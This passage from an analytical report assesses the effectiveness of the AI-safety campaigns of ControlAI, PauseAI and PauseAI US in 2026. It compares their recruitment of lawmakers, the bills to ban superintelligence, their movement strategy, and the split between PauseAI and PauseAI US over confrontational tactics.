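The main attempt to evaluate these numbers is a 2026 study by lgonza and a co-author. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff founded. They let ControlAI comment on the draft before publication. They disclose all of this and invite criticism.

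They chose eight British campaigns that differed in size, method and subject, then compared how fast each had recruited supporters and how many staff it had used. The yearly rates below are calculated from their totals.

| Campaign | Supporters | Period | Staff working on parliament | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | About 3 | 94 |
| The Big Ask (climate law) | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 10–20 | 118 |
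| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 MPs | 12 months | 3–5 | 87 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 246 MPs and peers | 5.5 years | 1–2 | 45 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | About 50 MPs | 3 years | 0.5–2, informal | 17 |
| Results UK (international development) | Over 375 members of parliamentary groups | 40 years | 6–8 | 9 |
| Conservative Environment Network | Over 130 at its peak | 15 years | 3–5 | 9 |
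| Palestine Solidarity Campaign pledge | 1,152 local councillors | 2 months | 1–3 | Not comparable |
| Greenpeace Climate Vote | 223,737 voters | 12 months | Unknown | Not comparable |

The paper concludes that ControlAI was among the fastest and most efficient of these campaigns, with about 31 parliamentarians a year per staff member working on parliament. It adds that ControlAI started with no contacts, no famous backers and little public interest in its subject. AI companies and their allies had at least 530 recorded meetings with ministers, while ControlAI had about one.

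This count favours ControlAI, though, because 32 of its 125 supporters sit in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, while Zero Hour's total includes only MPs and peers at Westminster. Without those 32, ControlAI recruited about 70 supporters a year, or 23 for each member of staff. Zero Hour recruited between 22 and 45 for each member of staff, so the figures do not support the claim that briefings work better than its method of pressure from constituents. This measure also leaves out Zero Hour's many volunteers. If only MPs are counted, each campaign recruited about 35 a year.

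Of the two campaigns closest to ControlAI's in speed, the Big Ask led to the Climate Change Act of 2008 and the People's Pledge contributed to the vote on leaving the EU. Both had the support of organised voters, which fits PauseAI's argument that briefings fail without such support. The paper acknowledges that getting signatures is not the same as changing policy, and that some lawmakers might have come to the same view unprompted.

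### What an endorsement is worth

The statement that lawmakers sign is milder than ControlAI's own demand and does not mention a ban. In it, they repeat the 2023 warning about extinction, describe superintelligence as a threat to national and global security, and ask the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI. Luciana Berger, who leads the campaign in the House of Lords, where she is a member, told Ahmed that success for her would include guardrails, formal recognition of the threat, and "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI.

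Signing also doesn't commit lawmakers to further work. One sceptic looked up five MPs on the list and found that only one, Ben Lake, had spoken publicly about superintelligence. Five is a tiny sample, but ControlAI's own figures also suggest that few signatories speak out. When it had 120 endorsements, it counted 21 public declarations.

A letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham in September 2026 is better evidence of support for a ban, because its signatories explicitly asked for one. More than 70 MPs and peers urged Burnham to back a law against building superintelligence and to seek an international agreement, Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. ControlAI published the letter.

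Parliament has discussed the subject more than it has acted on it. The House of Lords held two debates in January 2026. In one, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026), a speaker cited the British committee that proposed a 14-day limit on embryo research long before scientists could keep embryos alive that long. Five days later, the government told the Lords it would legislate "where necessary" but without "stifling innovation", according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 3rd February 2026* (2026).

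On 18 March the Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled amendment NC12 to a cybersecurity bill, with 11 MPs from three parties as co-sponsors. The amendment would let ministers order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. It would also cover individual AI systems and define superintelligence in law, but would not stop anyone from building it. The Commons had not considered the amendment by early May, and no record of a later vote has been found.

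Sobel went further on 8 September and introduced a bill to ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. ControlAI had drafted it with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. The government rejected the bill as the wrong approach. Bills like this usually have little chance without government backing, as MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes, and MPs often use them to draw attention to an issue. The bill's next debate was due on 13 November, but no report of the outcome has been found.

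The endorsements have therefore brought ControlAI allies who will table its texts. It had no such allies in 2024. The endorsements have not led to a law or won the government's agreement. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described the government as unable to agree in October on how far AI rules should go.

### Canada and the United States

In Canada, ControlAI began with one employee, Samuel Buteau, an AI researcher with no policy experience. ControlAI reports that he and his colleagues briefed more than 120 MPs and senators in just over nine months. Leahy and Alfour testified about extinction risk to the House of Commons ethics committee in December 2025, and Miotti did so in March 2026. Leahy appeared before a Senate committee in April.

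ControlAI credits its own work for these hearings. Its staff did testify, but no account from the committees confirms why they took up the subject. ControlAI also does not say how many endorsements it won in Canada, so nobody can compare the success rate of its briefings there with the rate in Britain.

Leahy now runs the American campaign from Washington. By spring 2026, ControlAI had briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 congressional offices. Most of these meetings were with aides, and ControlAI has not published a list of American supporters like its British one. It has also helped people send over 195,000 messages to elected officials. It refuses to support moratoriums on data centres, a popular cause among other critics of AI, because they would not prevent superintelligence.

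ControlAI pays YouTube creators to reach voters. Its own channel drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026, while a single paid collaboration got 1.6 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). View counts don't measure how many viewers accepted the message.

The Kill Switch Act, one of two American bills that overlap with ControlAI's aims, would let the government intervene quickly when an AI system goes rogue. Rep. Ted Lieu's office lists ControlAI among several groups that support the bill. Lieu signed the statement on extinction risk in 2023, before ControlAI existed.

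The other bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI until a new federal agency wrote safety rules. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include systems that only match people across a broad range of tasks. Most people would call that AGI, so the ban would reach further than ControlAI's. There is no evidence that ControlAI wrote the bill. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it faces "long odds" in Congress.

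### Burnham's proposal

On 30 November 2026, Burnham warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, and said he wanted an agreement in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) calls the planned agreement the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use of AI.

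A company could accept all of this and keep working towards superintelligence, as long as people oversaw the work and outsiders checked it. ControlAI's plan would forbid that work because its leaders do not believe anyone can oversee a superintelligence. Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). ControlAI instead wants countries to pass their own bans first and use them to build support for a treaty.

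The September letter had asked Burnham to use the G20 presidency for an international agreement, and he now plans to do so. This does not prove that the letter persuaded him. ControlAI says it briefed the Prime Minister's office, but it had reported that meeting by May, before Burnham took over. He also had other reasons to act, including the AI Security Institute's findings and evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry the week before.

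## PauseAI and PauseAI US: growth and separation

ControlAI briefs lawmakers, while PauseAI and PauseAI US try to get those lawmakers' voters to care about the issue. The two PauseAI groups share a central demand, but they have separate leaders and disagree about how to treat the people who build AI. Around September 2026, PauseAI publicly withdrew its support from the leadership of PauseAI US.

### Elmore's route to protest

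Holly Elmore researched animal welfare at Rethink Priorities, a think tank with roots in effective altruism, before she began protesting AI in 2023. Her first protests were small. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, she said 25 people had protested outside Meta's office, correcting the interviewer, who remembered ten. At the protest before the Bletchley summit, her group wore orange shirts and asked the summit to stay focused on safety, because official messages had also begun to reassure industry.

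In February 2024 PauseAI US protested outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco with Kirchner's "No AGI". OpenAI had dropped a ban on military uses from its usage policies a month earlier, so Elmore added a smaller demand to the call for a pause, that OpenAI do no work for the military. She later corrected an error in her description of the protest. In *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, she called it "a very unfortunate mistake" and explained that she was still handling the media alone. She planned to have her first employee check everything the group published.

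A critic whom Elmore calls Mikhail thought she should have done more, or dropped the military demand. By her account, he also wanted effective altruists to set up "mechanisms" to prevent "unilateral action" of this kind. She felt he was accusing her of lying. An error that its author corrects is a weak reason for a community to supervise anyone's protests, though it does show the risk of relying on one person to check a campaign's facts.

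Elmore's relations with effective altruists got worse. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she wrote that she had spent a lot of time answering their questions during a vote on where to send donations. She ranked well but got none of the money distributed through the vote, though some donors gave separately. She no longer thought effective altruists were worth trying to convince, and she predicted that the movement would split into friends and opponents of the AI industry. She also argued that the only meaningful technical safety work would come after a pause. PauseAI US raised $100,000 in another fundraiser, enough to cover more than a third of 2025.

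Felix De Simone, the group's organising director, lobbies Congress from Washington and runs workshops on writing to legislators. Volunteers contacted California's legislature during the hearings on SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of frontier AI. In 2026 the group held a conference in Washington with a lobbying workshop, meetings with congressional offices and a protest in front of the Capitol. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* (2026), an attendee's account, describes the conference as "really, really good", though its writer already shared the group's sense of urgency.

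### Plain demands and moral blame

PauseAI US expects protests to shift the Overton window, first for the public and then for elected officials. It argues that people look for a reaction in proportion to the danger, and wonder why nobody is in the streets if AI companies are risking everyone's life. It says that protesting openly for a pause provides that reaction and makes it easier for others to voice the idea.

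Elmore also blames individuals morally. She wrote on X that "It's wrong to work for the AI companies and it's wrong to defend them", and rejected the idea that campaigners could say this nicely. Others in the movement make exceptions for people who work almost entirely on safety.

One reader of *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* objected that people leaving the field one by one cannot bring about a pause, because many researchers see no serious risk and will carry on, and cheaper computing will help them catch up with what the others would have built. This is a good objection to resignations as a way of stopping AI, but a weaker one to stigma as a way of preparing for a law, since a government will find it easier to forbid work that the public already considers disgraceful. Shaming may also fail to build support for a law. Another sceptic pointed out that harsh moral condemnation does not seem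 to have worked well in animal advocacy, the field Elmore came from.

### Fournes and the federation

Maxime Fournes became PauseAI's chief executive in December 2025, and Meindertsma now sits on its board. Fournes had worked in machine learning for about ten years before running the French group, Pause IA, where he worked full-time without pay for two years. PauseAI's *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes* credits that group's protests with about 30 articles in the French press.

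About twenty people used to shape PauseAI's direction, with a different mix at each meeting. Fournes replaced this arrangement with a small paid executive team and an advisory council of senior volunteers. A charter from PauseAI Global (2026), dated 26 March, commits the federation to calling for a pause and bars it from calling for a permanent stop. Chapters run their own campaigns but may not contradict the shared positions, and PauseAI Global can revoke their licence to use the name.

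PauseAI wants the pause to last until people know how to develop frontier AI safely "and under democratic control". A technical breakthrough could meet the first condition without meeting the second, so safety research alone would not determine when the pause should end.

### The legislator without voters

In about June 2026, Da Rui and Fournes set out the strategy in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. They imagine a ControlAI expert briefing a member of the European Parliament, who is persuaded that the danger is real but does nothing. Acting would mean fighting an industry that her government is courting, and none of her constituents has ever written to her about the issue. If many of them had been writing for six months, it would be politically feasible for her to act on the same briefing.

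They say this happened to them in February 2026, when PauseAI held a conference at the European Parliament. Eight members attended, and one of them, Saskia Bricmont, agreed with PauseAI but asked for more public support. A politician can say that without committing to anything, so her answer is weak evidence that she would act if the support came. ControlAI's experience in Britain fits their account better. More than 100 lawmakers endorsed its statement, but far fewer did anything further.

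Da Rui and Fournes list five conditions for a pause:

1. enough visible public support to reward leaders who sign a treaty;
2. agreement among experts and other influential people that pausing is the responsible choice;
3. enough political will in several major powers to make staying out unattractive;
4. a technical and legal plan that is ready to use;
5. an organisation able to turn a sudden event into political action.

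PauseAI wants to supply public support, political will and readiness for a sudden event, and leaves expert agreement and the technical plan mostly to others. This division of labour comes from the social movement strategist Bill Moyer, who argued that a lasting movement needs four roles at once and tends to stall if one is missing.

| Moyer's role | What it does | Who fills it, according to PauseAI |
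|---|---|---|
| Citizen | Makes concern normal and respectable | The informed public, science communicators, experts such as Hinton and Bengio |
| Change Agent | Organises concerned people into a lasting force | PauseAI |
| Reformer | Briefs politicians and drafts policy | ControlAI and MIRI |
| Rebel | Forces the issue onto the agenda through defiance | Groups that build on general anger at AI |

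PauseAI knows that its protests make it look like a Rebel, one of the roles in Moyer's scheme. It says it holds them to show how many people care, and wants them to look mainstream. Da Rui and Fournes admit that the scheme is a rule of thumb. It describes how roles can support each other, but a donor cannot use it to work out which role most needs the next $100,000.

### Objections to PauseAI's plan

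PauseAI has no organisation of its own in the United States or China, where companies build nearly all frontier AI. One potential donor gave this as the main reason for not contributing. PauseAI's supporters reply that other governments can press both powers to negotiate, and that countries outside the rivalry can propose terms without seeming to surrender. The donor guessed that a treaty would be three times as likely to succeed if it started with American policymakers, but had no evidence for the figure. Even if starting elsewhere hurts a treaty's chances less than that, the treaty fails without both countries, and PauseAI is still only building contacts in Asia.

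Another objection is that governments can act without public pressure. In June 2026 the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable model, though no visible movement had asked for this. Fournes conceded that it would be too strong to say policymakers never act without voters behind them, but he argued that one official can reverse another's overnight decision just as quickly, whereas a treaty has to last. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the government allowed the model back on 1 July, which supports his argument.

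A large movement may also drift from its purpose. One volunteer director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other complaints against AI. Companies or politicians could then use the movement to promote rules that entrench the leading developers. PauseAI tries to prevent this with a single demand that is hard to weaken, along with the charter and the licence. These let the leaders control official statements, but they cannot make members care about extinction. A participant in the London march of February 2026 complained that PauseAI's own speaker there never mentioned extinction.

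A critic in *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?* thought the whole approach premature because it copies the climate movement without a comparable scientific consensus. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* claims that its views "echo scientific consensus", but the scientists it cites are Hinton and Stuart Russell. PauseAI weakens its case by claiming a consensus on the basis of two eminent experts, though their views are enough to justify taking a risk seriously.

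### Money and marchers

When da Rui and Fournes wrote, PauseAI had spent less than $600,000 in three years and was due to run out of money in October 2026. They asked for $300,000 a year for it to survive, about $1 million to carry out its plan, or about $3.5 million to add paid campaigns and more staff. No known source shows whether PauseAI got the money. In late November, Gates (2026) still described grassroots groups as badly underfunded in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, and wanted donors to act within weeks.

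Some national groups do not depend on PauseAI Global. The French group, Pause IA, has more than a hundred paying members and pays its own staff. Boero (2026) reported in *Une marche pour arrêter la course l'IA va traverser Paris* that it had called a march in Paris for 14 November 2026, from the American embassy to the Chinese embassy, to demand a treaty. The British group relied more on PauseAI Global, which could fund it only until the end of June, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*.

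About 300 people joined the London march in February 2026, which went from OpenAI's offices to those of Google DeepMind and Meta. PauseAI called it the largest AI safety protest up to then. Da Rui and Fournes add that people who came because of present-day harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord" at a meeting afterwards. One participant, the same one who had missed any mention of extinction, disputes this. In that account, each table just listed its worries, nobody seemed to change their mind, and the organisers had agreed on the demand before the march.

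Supporters have estimated that attendance doubles about every seven months. A reader of *One year of PauseAI UK* used that rate to project growth from 300 people in early 2026 to 600 in October and about 10,000 in February 2029. The hopeful scenario under discussion had a million marchers, about 100 times as many.

The estimate roughly fits the first and last turnouts on record. PauseAI's first protest, in May 2023, drew only a handful of people. Doubling every seven months for 33 months would multiply a crowd by 26, turning 11 or 12 people into the 300 who marched in February 2026. But two years of slow growth followed by one successful march would fit these two turnouts equally well. PauseAI also organised the February march with groups that campaign on other harms, so some of the 300 were those groups' supporters. A fair test would compare several marches in the same city with similar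 partners.

### The attack on Altman's home

On 10 April 2026, a 20-year-old man allegedly tried to firebomb Altman's home in San Francisco. Goldman reported that PauseAI and StopAI both faced questions as a result. PauseAI condemned the attack as both morally wrong and harmful to the cause. It acknowledged that some people feel desperate and have lost faith in democracy, but assured them that a pause is "entirely achievable".

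In the same statement, PauseAI rejected personal attacks in general, calling them unethical even where they might help. Its code of conduct for protesters already forbade both verbal aggression and physical violence. Da Rui and Fournes later listed a link with violence among the movement's main dangers, and thought it would be catastrophic if PauseAI did not cut that link quickly.

### The break with PauseAI US

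By the summer, the shared name had become a problem. One commenter on da Rui and Fournes's essay wrote that each organisation's conduct would reflect on the other until one of them changed its name. Dave Kasten, who works in AI safety, argued that nobody could properly evaluate PauseAI without understanding what PauseAI US does. He accused Elmore of repeated personal attacks on him and others, and said she had compared him to a supporter of slavery after he went to a conference that Anthropic employees also attended. He said both organisations had refused to take a stand against the attacks.

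Alvaro Cuba, one of three employees at PauseAI US, defended Elmore's approach. He argued that people who join AI companies otherwise hear only praise on social media, and that someone should confront them with the view that their work is wrong. He included sales and design staff in this criticism, saying they could find other jobs. He also said the group's priority was getting volunteers to meet congressional staff in their home districts, not Elmore's posts. Another reader went through her posts and found much to like and nothing especially out of line.

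Kasten also thought, with some justification, that PauseAI had said too little about its early ties to PauseAI US. Da Rui and Fournes called PauseAI US "a distinct entity", but PauseAI's website listed it as one of the national organisations in its network.

In about September, Fournes sent supporters an email announcing that "PauseAI officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership". PauseAI would still criticise harmful actions, but it condemned attacks on anyone's character as incompatible with its commitment to non-violence. Fournes argued that the movement would not win "by vilifying the people we're trying to bring to the table". He also suggested that the AI safety community was starting to favour a pause, and that PauseAI should make it easy for people to change sides.

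According to one critic's summary, Elmore favours confrontation because the emergency leaves little time and people find polite criticism easy to ignore. The critic says she also believes that an angry exchange may be the first step towards a change of mind, and that public call-outs bring in donations and recruits. Elmore had earlier written that her posts on X represent the outlook of PauseAI US, so PauseAI could hardly treat them as private.

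Elmore's call for "Nuremberg trials" intensified the argument. In a blog post, she imagined a disaster that convinced the world of the danger and asked what would happen to the people responsible. They might say that no law had forbidden superintelligence, but she answered that defendants at Nuremberg had also argued that their acts were not crimes when they committed them. According to one critic, she wanted to try all employees of AI companies, including those who work on safety.

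Her defenders replied that a trial is the lawful alternative to violence, and that most people would want to prosecute anyone who knowingly built a machine that might kill everybody. Opponents pointed out that the American constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. Some defenders accepted this and would rely on existing offences such as reckless endangerment. That may work legally, but people who expect to stand trial if the movement wins still have a strong reason to fight it, and safety researchers inside the companies have less reason to give campaigners evidence they could show to politicians.

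PauseAI had good grounds to separate from PauseAI US but gave a poor reason. Campaigners have to judge whether a company's leaders will keep their promises, and past conduct is their best evidence. Treating such judgements of character as a breach of non-violence makes them harder to discuss. PauseAI does not fully keep to this rule either, since da Rui and Fournes describe some company and state actors as "just reckless" and ready to gamble with everyone's lives. A narrower rule would have been easier to defend, such as publishing evidence about what people did and leaving individual members to judge their motives.

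The practical case for separating is stronger. A volunteer said that Elmore's hostility had made them hesitate to join PauseAI UK, because they assumed that PauseAI approved of it. Elmore's defenders hope for a radical flank effect, in which her harshness makes other campaigners look moderate. One of them believes that scholars roughly agree that such effects are real, though he has little confidence in the field. Even if they are right, the effect helps only if the public can tell the moderates from the radicals, which is difficult when both call themselves PauseAI, and withdrawing an endorsement doesn't change that.

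Some observers suspected that money also played a part, because large donors disliked PauseAI US and avoided PauseAI by association. PauseAI was weeks from running out of money, but there is no published evidence that this drove the decision. The separation also ended PauseAI's link to the only organisation with its name in the United States, the country that matters most to its plan, although its email invited American volunteers to keep working with it.

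### Newer groups and Amodei's "pacing"

By then, other campaigns were asking the public for something similar. Irreplaceable, an American group, demands "a say", "a stake" and "a slowdown", and campaigns on jobs, children and electricity bills as well as extinction risk. Team Human's petition, *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, calls for a global slowdown through international agreements. It is fronted by online creators who claim more than 300 million subscribers combined. In *Memo*, Grace (2026) proposed Firebell, whose members would endorse a statement that AI is an emergency and then spread the alarm, in some cases by ringing bells.

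These groups can reach people who would never join a march for a treaty. They also test PauseAI's belief that a movement needs one precise demand, since "slowdown" could mean almost anything from a short delay to a halt. Wiblin (2026) writes in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is moving dangerously fast, but he agrees with PauseAI that it is not yet one of the issues they care about most.

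The companies also began to talk about slowing down. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Yildirim (2026) reported in *Politicians to Humanity* that Altman and Musk supported him, but that the politicians who could have required a slowdown were not ready to do so.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei opposes a general halt and instead proposes "pacing", which includes outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. His plan would let companies keep building stronger systems unless a government finds a reason to stop them, whereas PauseAI's would not let them restart until someone has shown that doing so is safe.
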